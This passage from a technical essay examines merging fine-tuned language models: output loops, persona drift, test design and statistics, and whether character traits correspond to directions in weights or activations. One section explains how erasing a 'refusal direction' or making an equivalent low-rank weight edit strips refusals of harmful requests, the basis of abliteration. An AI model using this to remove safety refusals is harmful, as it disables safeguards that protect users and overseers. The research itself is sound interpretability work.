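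Blending can evidently damage a model's ability to end its answers even when the templates match. *QAM* (2026) describes an average of checkpoints from a single training run, which all share a tokenizer and a format. On school mathematics problems, few of the averaged model's outputs contained the expected marker before the final answer. Many lacked line breaks, got stuck repeating ten-token phrases and ran far too long. The normal layout and length returned as the weights moved towards a more careful average of the same checkpoints.

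The fault may also come from a parent model. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model that was fine-tuned on 3,500 synthetic financial summaries, without any merging, repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. A version trained on 1,000 summaries did not. The paper attributes the loops to overlearning the format of the examples, and they occurred mostly on prompts that resembled the training data. A few general questions might therefore miss the problem in a role-play parent, so it needs testing on role-play scenes.

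Loops are easy to measure. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models shrunk by removing weights, measures how much of a text its most common repeated phrase covers. If an eight-word sentence appears 30 times in a 300-word reply, it covers 80% of the reply. The paper also finds that a loop commonly starts at an identifiable point, and that changing a token or two there can prevent it. Whether a given reply loops is therefore partly luck, so one clean reply per prompt is weak evidence that a blend doesn't loop.

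### A character that drifts

No one appears to have published a test of merged models over long role-play conversations. Studies of other models show that characters drift even without merging. *Persona-Pruner* (2026) tested role-play models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated partner, and most of the comparison models became less faithful to their character over time. To tell whether merging caused a blend to drift, its maker needs to test the parent models in the same conversation.

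Merging could plausibly make drift worse. A blend with half of each parent's changes may have no dominant manner, so which parent it resembles depends on the latest message. Its earlier replies are also part of its input, so one reply in an assistant's voice makes another more likely. The Naphula merge that answered some sensitive prompts freely and refused others may be an example, though damaged weights would also explain its behavior.

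The topic can matter too. Sun and colleagues compared the internal signals of their personality fine-tunes with those of the original model. On personality questions, the signals diverged increasingly in the deeper layers, but on school mathematics problems they hardly differed. A merged model may therefore show much less of its personality when doing arithmetic than when talking about itself.

### A test that a reader can run

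A fair test of a merge between a role-play model and an instruct model would include six models: their common ancestor, both parents, and blends with 25%, 50% and 75% of the role-play model. Testers need the parents to tell what the merge changed, and several blends to tell whether a different ratio would have fixed a problem. The instruct parent is also worth testing a second time with a well-written character prompt, to see how prompting compares with merging.

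Every model should get the same prompts, template, temperature, length limit and level of compression. The repetition penalty, a setting that discourages recently used words, should be off at first because it can hide loops. If the parents learned different templates, each should also be tested with its own. If a parent behaves well only with its own template, its problems with the shared one come from formatting rather than personality.

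The first test takes the least work. Thirty prompts per model, with several replies to each, are enough to reveal gross faults: replies that hit the length limit, print labels or template text, or mostly repeat one phrase. If a blend fails this test, its personality isn't worth judging. The rest of the test needs three separate scores.

**Ability.** Song and Zheng describe dividing the merged model's score on each task by the score of the parent that specialises in it. They also mention combining these ratios with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when there is a severe loss on one task. If a blend keeps 95% of one parent's score and 50% of the other's, the ordinary average is 72.5% and the geometric mean is 68.9%. They warn that testing abilities one at a time can overstate how well a merge works. Some prompts should therefore require both parents' skills at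 once, such as staying in character as a ship's cook while giving a recipe in exactly six numbered steps.

A test of refusals should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Each reply should be classed as answered, refused or broken. Broken replies need their own category because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a model that can't answer anything looks very safe.

Readers should judge tone by comparing pairs of replies to the same prompt, shown in random order without the models' names, and choosing the one that better fits a written description of the character. If they prefer the blend in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result is only just distinguishable from chance. A judge model can extend the test cheaply if it agrees with people on a sample of the comparisons. *Persona-Pruner* had 50 people rank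 replies for storyline, human-likeness and fidelity to the character, which is more informative than asking which reply is "better".

In a test of long conversations, a fixed script gives every model the same user messages, but some will fit the replies badly. A simulated user responds more naturally, but each model then has a different conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) uses a shared set of user messages and a comparison model with no persona. It also asks its test questions at set points in existing dialogues, which avoids generating a new long dialogue for each question. A hobbyist could save a 30-turn conversation with each model, make copies that stop at turns 2, 15 and 30, and ask the same ten questions in each copy, some about the character's life and others about unrelated subjects.

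People agree more easily on faults than on quality. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, describes a role-play benchmark that deducts points for specific failures such as breaking character or contradicting the story's logic. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks each line against the character description and earlier lines, and also checks the character's answers to questions. These consistency measures can reward dull dialogue. Llama scored lower than Mistral on some of the 2025 paper's measures, which the paper links to Llama's more varied dialogue. A consistency score is most useful alongside the readers' preferences.

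### How many prompts are enough

Suppose one parent truly refuses 10% of a certain kind of request and the blend refuses 20%. If each model answers $n$ different prompts, the standard error of the difference between their measured refusal rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8}{n}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 50 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. A difference usually counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so a test of this size would detect the doubling only about three times in ten.

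A test detects a true difference four times in five if that difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 10 percentage points, setting $0.1 = 2.8\times0.5/\sqrt n$ gives $\sqrt n=14$, so $n=196$, or about 200 prompts per model. Distinguishing 10% from 15% would take about 680.

Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for using many different prompts. Ten replies to each of 20 prompts also make 200 replies, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 200 replies give only about as much information as 36 independent ones. Giving both models the same prompts helps, because the analysis can then be limited to the prompts where they differ. In the best case, where the blend refuses everything the parent refuses plus another tenth of the prompts, fewer than 80 prompts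 would be enough.

The same arithmetic applies to makers' claims of "zero refusals". A model that refuses none of 20 test prompts could still have a true refusal rate of nearly 14%. Testing each of the six models above on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts would produce 2,400 replies, which would take a home computer a little over three hours at five seconds per reply.

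## What merging shows about where character lies

In merging experiments, makers can strengthen or weaken some traits and transfer them to another model. This suggests that such a trait corresponds to a direction in weight space, a fixed pattern of change to the weights that a maker can add in larger or smaller amounts.

The claim that a trait corresponds to a direction in weight space is trivially true if it only means that some direction leads from an ordinary model to an outgoing one, since this holds for any two checkpoints of the same shape. It becomes interesting if moving in that direction also changes the trait at weights that training never reached. Let $B(\theta)$ be the average score for a trait, on a fixed set of prompts, of a model with weights $\theta$. A task vector $\tau$ corresponds to the trait if $B(\theta_0+\alpha\tau)$ changes steadily with $\alpha$, even at values that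 training never reached. Adding $\alpha\tau$ to a different fine-tune of the same ancestor should have a similar effect, and so should adding it alongside the vectors for other traits.

The personality vectors that Sun and colleagues made from Llama fine-tunes passed the scaling test easily. They also transferred, though unevenly, to role-play, Korean and Chinese models. They did much worse when combined.

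### Three readings of the evidence

On the storage reading, the task vector contains the trait. Fine-tuning is the only difference between the outgoing model and its ancestor, so whatever makes the model outgoing without a prompt must be in that difference. The vector's effect also carried over to other languages. Fine-tuning for low agreeableness seemed to produce a nastier character than researchers could get by steering with patterns taken from prompted replies.

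On the amplification reading, the ancestor could already express the trait, and the task vector only makes it the default. A model trained on a huge amount of text has had to predict the words of many outgoing, anxious and cruel people, and a short prompt can often make it write like one of them. Ten thousand dialogues and 40 minutes of training seem too little to build extraversion from nothing, but they could easily change which character the model plays when nobody specifies one.

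If merging works because the models' weights are close together, the results are little evidence about character in particular. Models fine-tuned from the same base model have such similar weights that almost any behaviour responds smoothly to small changes in them. Ilharco and colleagues' weight arithmetic also works on image classifiers, which have no personality.

These readings can be partly true together. Closeness might explain why the arithmetic works, for example, while amplification explains what the arithmetic changes.

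### What closeness alone predicts

The closeness reading follows from a standard approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of $B$ at the ancestor, a list of numbers giving how fast the trait score changes as each weight changes. Then

$$B(\theta_0+\alpha\tau)=B(\theta_0)+\alpha\,g\cdot\tau+R,\qquad |R|\le\tfrac{K}{2}\,\alpha^2\lVert\tau\rVert^2,$$

where $g\cdot\tau$ multiplies each entry of $g$ by the matching entry of $\tau$ and adds up the results, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of $B$ in the region. Halving α halves the middle term but cuts the limit on the error $R$ to a quarter. For a small enough α, the score therefore follows a straight line.

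This derivation isn't specific to character, and $B$ could just as well measure the share of correctly conjugated French verbs. Fine-tuning on outgoing dialogue also makes it very likely that the line slopes as expected, because it moves the weights in directions that make outgoing replies more probable.

The other kinds of arithmetic follow in the same way. Adding two vectors changes the score by about $\alpha\,g\cdot\tau_A+\beta\,g\cdot\tau_B$, so their effects add up. Subtracting a vector reverses its effect. If another fine-tune has weights $\theta_0+\kappa$, the score's gradient there differs from $g$ by at most $K\lVert\kappa\rVert$, so a vector that works on the ancestor should also work on any fine-tune close to it. A smooth rise in a trait score between coefficients of 0 and 1 is therefore weak evidence that the trait has a special place in the weights.

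The approximation is not guaranteed to hold for large coefficients, where the personality results are more informative. Fine-tuning for high extraversion raised Llama's score by 1.68, so subtracting that vector should lower it from 2.80 to 1.12. The measured score was fairly close, at 1.35. Fine-tuning for low extraversion lowered the score by 0.85, so subtracting that vector should raise it to 3.65, but the measured score was 2.75. Subtracting the low-neuroticism vector should have given a neuroticism score of 2.94, but the result was 1.75.

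Distance can't explain these failures. A coefficient of −1 leaves the model half as far from its ancestor as a coefficient of 2, and the leading error term, which grows with α², should be only a quarter as large. Yet the traits were still getting stronger at 2, so something about the direction must matter too. The comparison is imperfect because the scores have a floor and a ceiling, and the subtracted models' disclaimers about having no feelings probably lowered their scores.

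### A direct test on image models

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested the straight-line explanation directly. They fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, on eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. They then added all eight task vectors to CLIP itself and, separately, to a version of it whose outputs change in exact proportion to changes in its weights.

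| Version of CLIP | Before merging | Straight-line version | Real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 75.2% | 85.1% |

The linear part of the response accounts for between 38% and 52% of the gain in accuracy. The rest depends on curvature, which the first-order argument does not include.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call weight disentanglement. Task vectors combine well if each one changes the network's output only on inputs for its own task. The digit vector may change the response to digits nonlinearly, as long as it doesn't change the response to traffic signs. In their tests, vectors interfered little near the ancestor and more when both coefficients exceeded 1. Networks with random weights lacked this property, so it comes from pre-training. This counts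 against closeness as a complete explanation, because vectors close to a random network don't combine the same way. A later paper, *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026), adds a penalty during fine-tuning to encourage the property.

Personality traits are difficult for this explanation because a single reply can be both outgoing and disagreeable, whereas a picture of a digit isn't also a picture of a traffic sign. Vectors for the two traits have to change the same outputs, so they can't be disentangled in this sense, though a personality vector and a mathematics vector could be. This fits Sun and colleagues' results, in which personality training hardly changed the internal signals on mathematics problems but five personality vectors combined poorly.

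### Whether the ancestor already had the trait

Sun and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already represent the Big Five traits and that personality vectors amplify them. Their main evidence comes from hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. They gave the questionnaire to the original Llama with an instruction to show a certain personality, and compared its hidden states with those of a model fine-tuned for that personality. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 in every layer. Without the instruction, the two models' hidden states diverged in the deeper layers.

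A similarity of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because hidden states have a lot in common whatever the text. In Ng's comparison of sentences in another model, two sentences with different content had a similarity of 0.882. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects the language and topic, and the other two reflect personality. The states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have entirely unrelated personality parts, yet their cosine similarity is

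$$\frac{3\times3+1\times0+0\times1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.90.$$

A better analysis would subtract the unprompted original model's hidden state from both and compare the changes. It would also compare the outgoing fine-tune with the original model prompted to be anxious. If the similarity between those two is still above 0.90, the figure reflects the shared questionnaire more than the shared trait.

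*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) makes amplification more plausible by deriving a way to convert the effect of a prompt into lasting changes to a model's weights. If a weight change can have the same effect as a prompt, a personality fine-tune may act much like a prompt that is always present.

Amplification can't explain everything that role-play training adds, such as the name of an invented character's home town that the model had never seen before. For a broad trait like extraversion, amplification seems the likelier explanation, mainly because the original Llama readily showed the trait when prompted. The hidden-state figure provides little further support for this explanation.

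### From weight changes to changes in the signal

Weights and activations are different kinds of thing. A direction in Llama 8B's weights has about eight billion entries, while a direction in its hidden state has 4,096. The simplest link between them is a rank-one change, which adds a matrix built from just two lists of numbers, $u$ and $k$, to a weight matrix $W$. If $h$ is the signal entering the matrix, the output becomes

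$$(W+\lambda\,u k^{\top})h = Wh+\lambda\,(k\cdot h)\,u.$$

The change always adds the same direction, $u$, to the output, in an amount that depends on how well the input matches $k$. With $\lambda=0.5$, $k=(2,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$, the change adds (0, 1) to the output for the input (1, 3) and nothing for the input (0, 3). Activation steering, by contrast, usually adds the same amount of one direction for every input.

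Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, and the change to each is a sum of rank-one pieces, up to 4,096 of them for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A single direction in weight space can therefore add many directions in activation space, each under different conditions.

The formula also describes amplification more precisely. If $k$ and $u$ are both the pattern for extraversion, the change strengthens that pattern wherever it already appears and does nothing where it is absent. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe personality fine-tuning this way. They show mathematically when traits can be combined or removed, but they assume that fine-tuning amplifies an existing pattern, so their mathematics can't be evidence that it does.

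### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as activation-space directions for character traits. Like the steering patterns described earlier, each is the difference between the average hidden states for answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

Researchers can steer a model with $v$, or they can measure how far its hidden states extend along $v$ without changing them. According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers have used persona vectors to monitor personality shifts and to alter traits during or after training.

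*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures traits by a judge model's rating, by the position of the hidden state along the vector, and by choices such as how much money the model shares. These measurements would be less likely to mislead than a questionnaire if applied to a merge. If a higher coefficient moves the hidden states along $v$ and makes the model share more, the weight change affects more than the model's description of itself.

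### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known behaviour that a single direction in activation space can control. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that separates activations for harmful instructions from those for harmless ones. Erasing this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

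Arditi and colleagues also proved that a particular low-rank edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the direction in the running model. This equivalence is the clearest link between the two kinds of direction and the basis of abliteration. It shows that a small weight change can control an important behaviour, but the behaviour isn't necessarily stored in the edited weights, since the edit only blocks a signal that the rest of the model produces.

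Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, from citing a policy to asking for missing details.

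*Minionese* (2026) reports that other researchers have found families of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for recognising harm. A model can apparently still recognise that a request is harmful after losing the tendency to refuse it.

These findings call for caution in interpreting trait scores. If 11 different directions can produce the same refusal rate, two quite different task vectors could produce the same extraversion score. A steady rise in the score shows that a direction affects the trait, but not that it is the only direction that does or the one the model normally uses. Similarly, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that a behaviour can return after further training even when that training does not reverse the weight edit that had changed it.

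### Combining persona directions

Persona vectors also overlap, though less than the weight vectors seem to. Hoppe and colleagues found that patterns for extraversion and openness were strongly related when trained separately, and that training them in sequence removed most of the overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found a similar relationship between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the patterns to be at right angles made steering much weaker, so its method separates only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. Some of the overlap may therefore be part of how the model expresses the traits.

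Feng and colleagues keep separate patterns for the two ends of each trait. To make a model more solitary, they add the solitary pattern instead of subtracting the outgoing one. Adding the vector for the opposite end of a trait also worked better than subtraction in the weights.

### Turning merges into steering, and steering into weight edits

Two papers from 2026 translate between weights and activations, in opposite directions. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start with fine-tunes and apply the straight-line approximation to the hidden state. For each fine-tune, they calculate how the hidden state at one layer begins to change as the fine-tune's coefficient rises from zero. Averaging this change over many prompts gives a fixed direction to add to the original model's hidden state.

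In one experiment, researchers trained three small models on three styles: overcomplicated analogies, bullet points, and archaic, elaborate language. They then switched the styles on in every combination and used classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by task arithmetic | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
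| Steering derived from the same fine-tunes | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Steering by average differences, as with persona vectors | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

Steering along a fixed direction reproduced much of merging's effect on bullet points and vocabulary but little of its effect on analogies. Keeping up an analogy probably requires different changes at different points in a reply, which a fixed direction can't supply. But the comparison favours merging, because the merge changed every layer and the steering changed only one. The gap between them therefore combines the losses from using a single layer and averaging over prompts with the error in the straight-line approximation.

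Three styles combined well when merged at full strength, whereas the five Big Five vectors combined poorly at strengths of 0.4 or less. Kunda and colleagues chose largely unrelated styles, so merging may work poorly for related traits rather than for character traits in general.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a steering direction into rank-one edits to individual attention heads and feed-forward units. The method is designed to amplify what these parts already contribute to that direction. Each edit adds the direction mostly on inputs for which the head or unit already contributes to it. The method does not edit parts that contribute little.

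At equal performance on other tasks, the edits outperformed the best ordinary steering by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed feed-forward units across many layers. Sun, Yan and colleagues didn't test personality, but this difference makes it unlikely that all aspects of character lie in the same kind of place.

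### A habit without a usable direction

Some habits may have no usable direction in activation space. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged their correct answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively.

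They looked for a direction in the hidden state, just before the second answer, that would predict whether the model was about to switch its answer. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model switched scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case where it kept its answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and they decided in advance that a usable direction had to reach 0.70.

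In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it. Each hidden state had 1,536 numbers, enough to split the 52 cases into almost any two groups by chance. In the full experiment, the direction scored only 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama on questions held out from the search. Shuffling the labels produced scores of up to about 0.58 by chance. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a direction when there was a clear one.

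Aamir and Bin Adil note that larger models, other positions in the network or more complex patterns might give a different answer. The result also doesn't show whether a merge could change the habit. Fine-tuning a model to hold firm would produce a task vector, and by the first-order argument, adding small amounts of it would probably work smoothly. A trait can therefore have a useful direction in weight space even if no simple direction in activation space predicts it.

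### Controls that would separate the readings

The most useful control for closeness is a task vector unrelated to character. A researcher could fine-tune the same Llama model on chemistry questions and test the resulting vector at the same coefficients and in the same Korean and Chinese models. If chemistry scores scale and transfer as smoothly as extraversion, smooth scaling and transfer are not specific to personality. The researcher should also give the personality questionnaire to models modified with the chemistry vector. If subtracting the vector lowers all five trait scores, the falls that Sun and colleagues saw are partly a general effect of damaging the model.

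The vectors need equal lengths for this comparison. In the first-order formula, a vector's effect is its length multiplied by how well it lines up with the gradient. A chemistry vector four times as long would have four times the effect at the same coefficient, even if it lined up no better. Rescaling the vectors layer by layer, as Choudhary and colleagues proposed for their task vectors of unequal length, would remove this advantage.

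A random direction of equal length is an easier but weaker control. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient is typically only about $1/\sqrt D$ in size. For eight billion weights, that is about 1/89,000, so the random vector should do almost nothing under either reading. Ilharco and colleagues found that their random vector had no effect on toxicity. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the weights would have worked, but it isn't evidence against closeness.

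A stronger control would be a model fine-tuned on the same personality dialogues, with high and low examples mixed at random. It would learn the chatty style without learning either end of a trait, so its task vector would show how much of each personality vector's effect comes from that shared style.

Separating storage from amplification requires a trait the ancestor can't already have, such as a greeting in an invented language. A researcher would fine-tune one copy of the ancestor to use the greeting and another to be outgoing, and record how each fine-tune changes the hidden states. They would then add each change to the hidden states of the unaltered ancestor. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses a similar procedure for an unsafe persona, taking a direction from a fine-tuned model and adding it to a separate one. If the ancestor becomes outgoing, its later layers could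 already turn that signal into outgoing replies, as amplification requires. If it can't produce the greeting, the missing part must be in the weights that fine-tuning changed.
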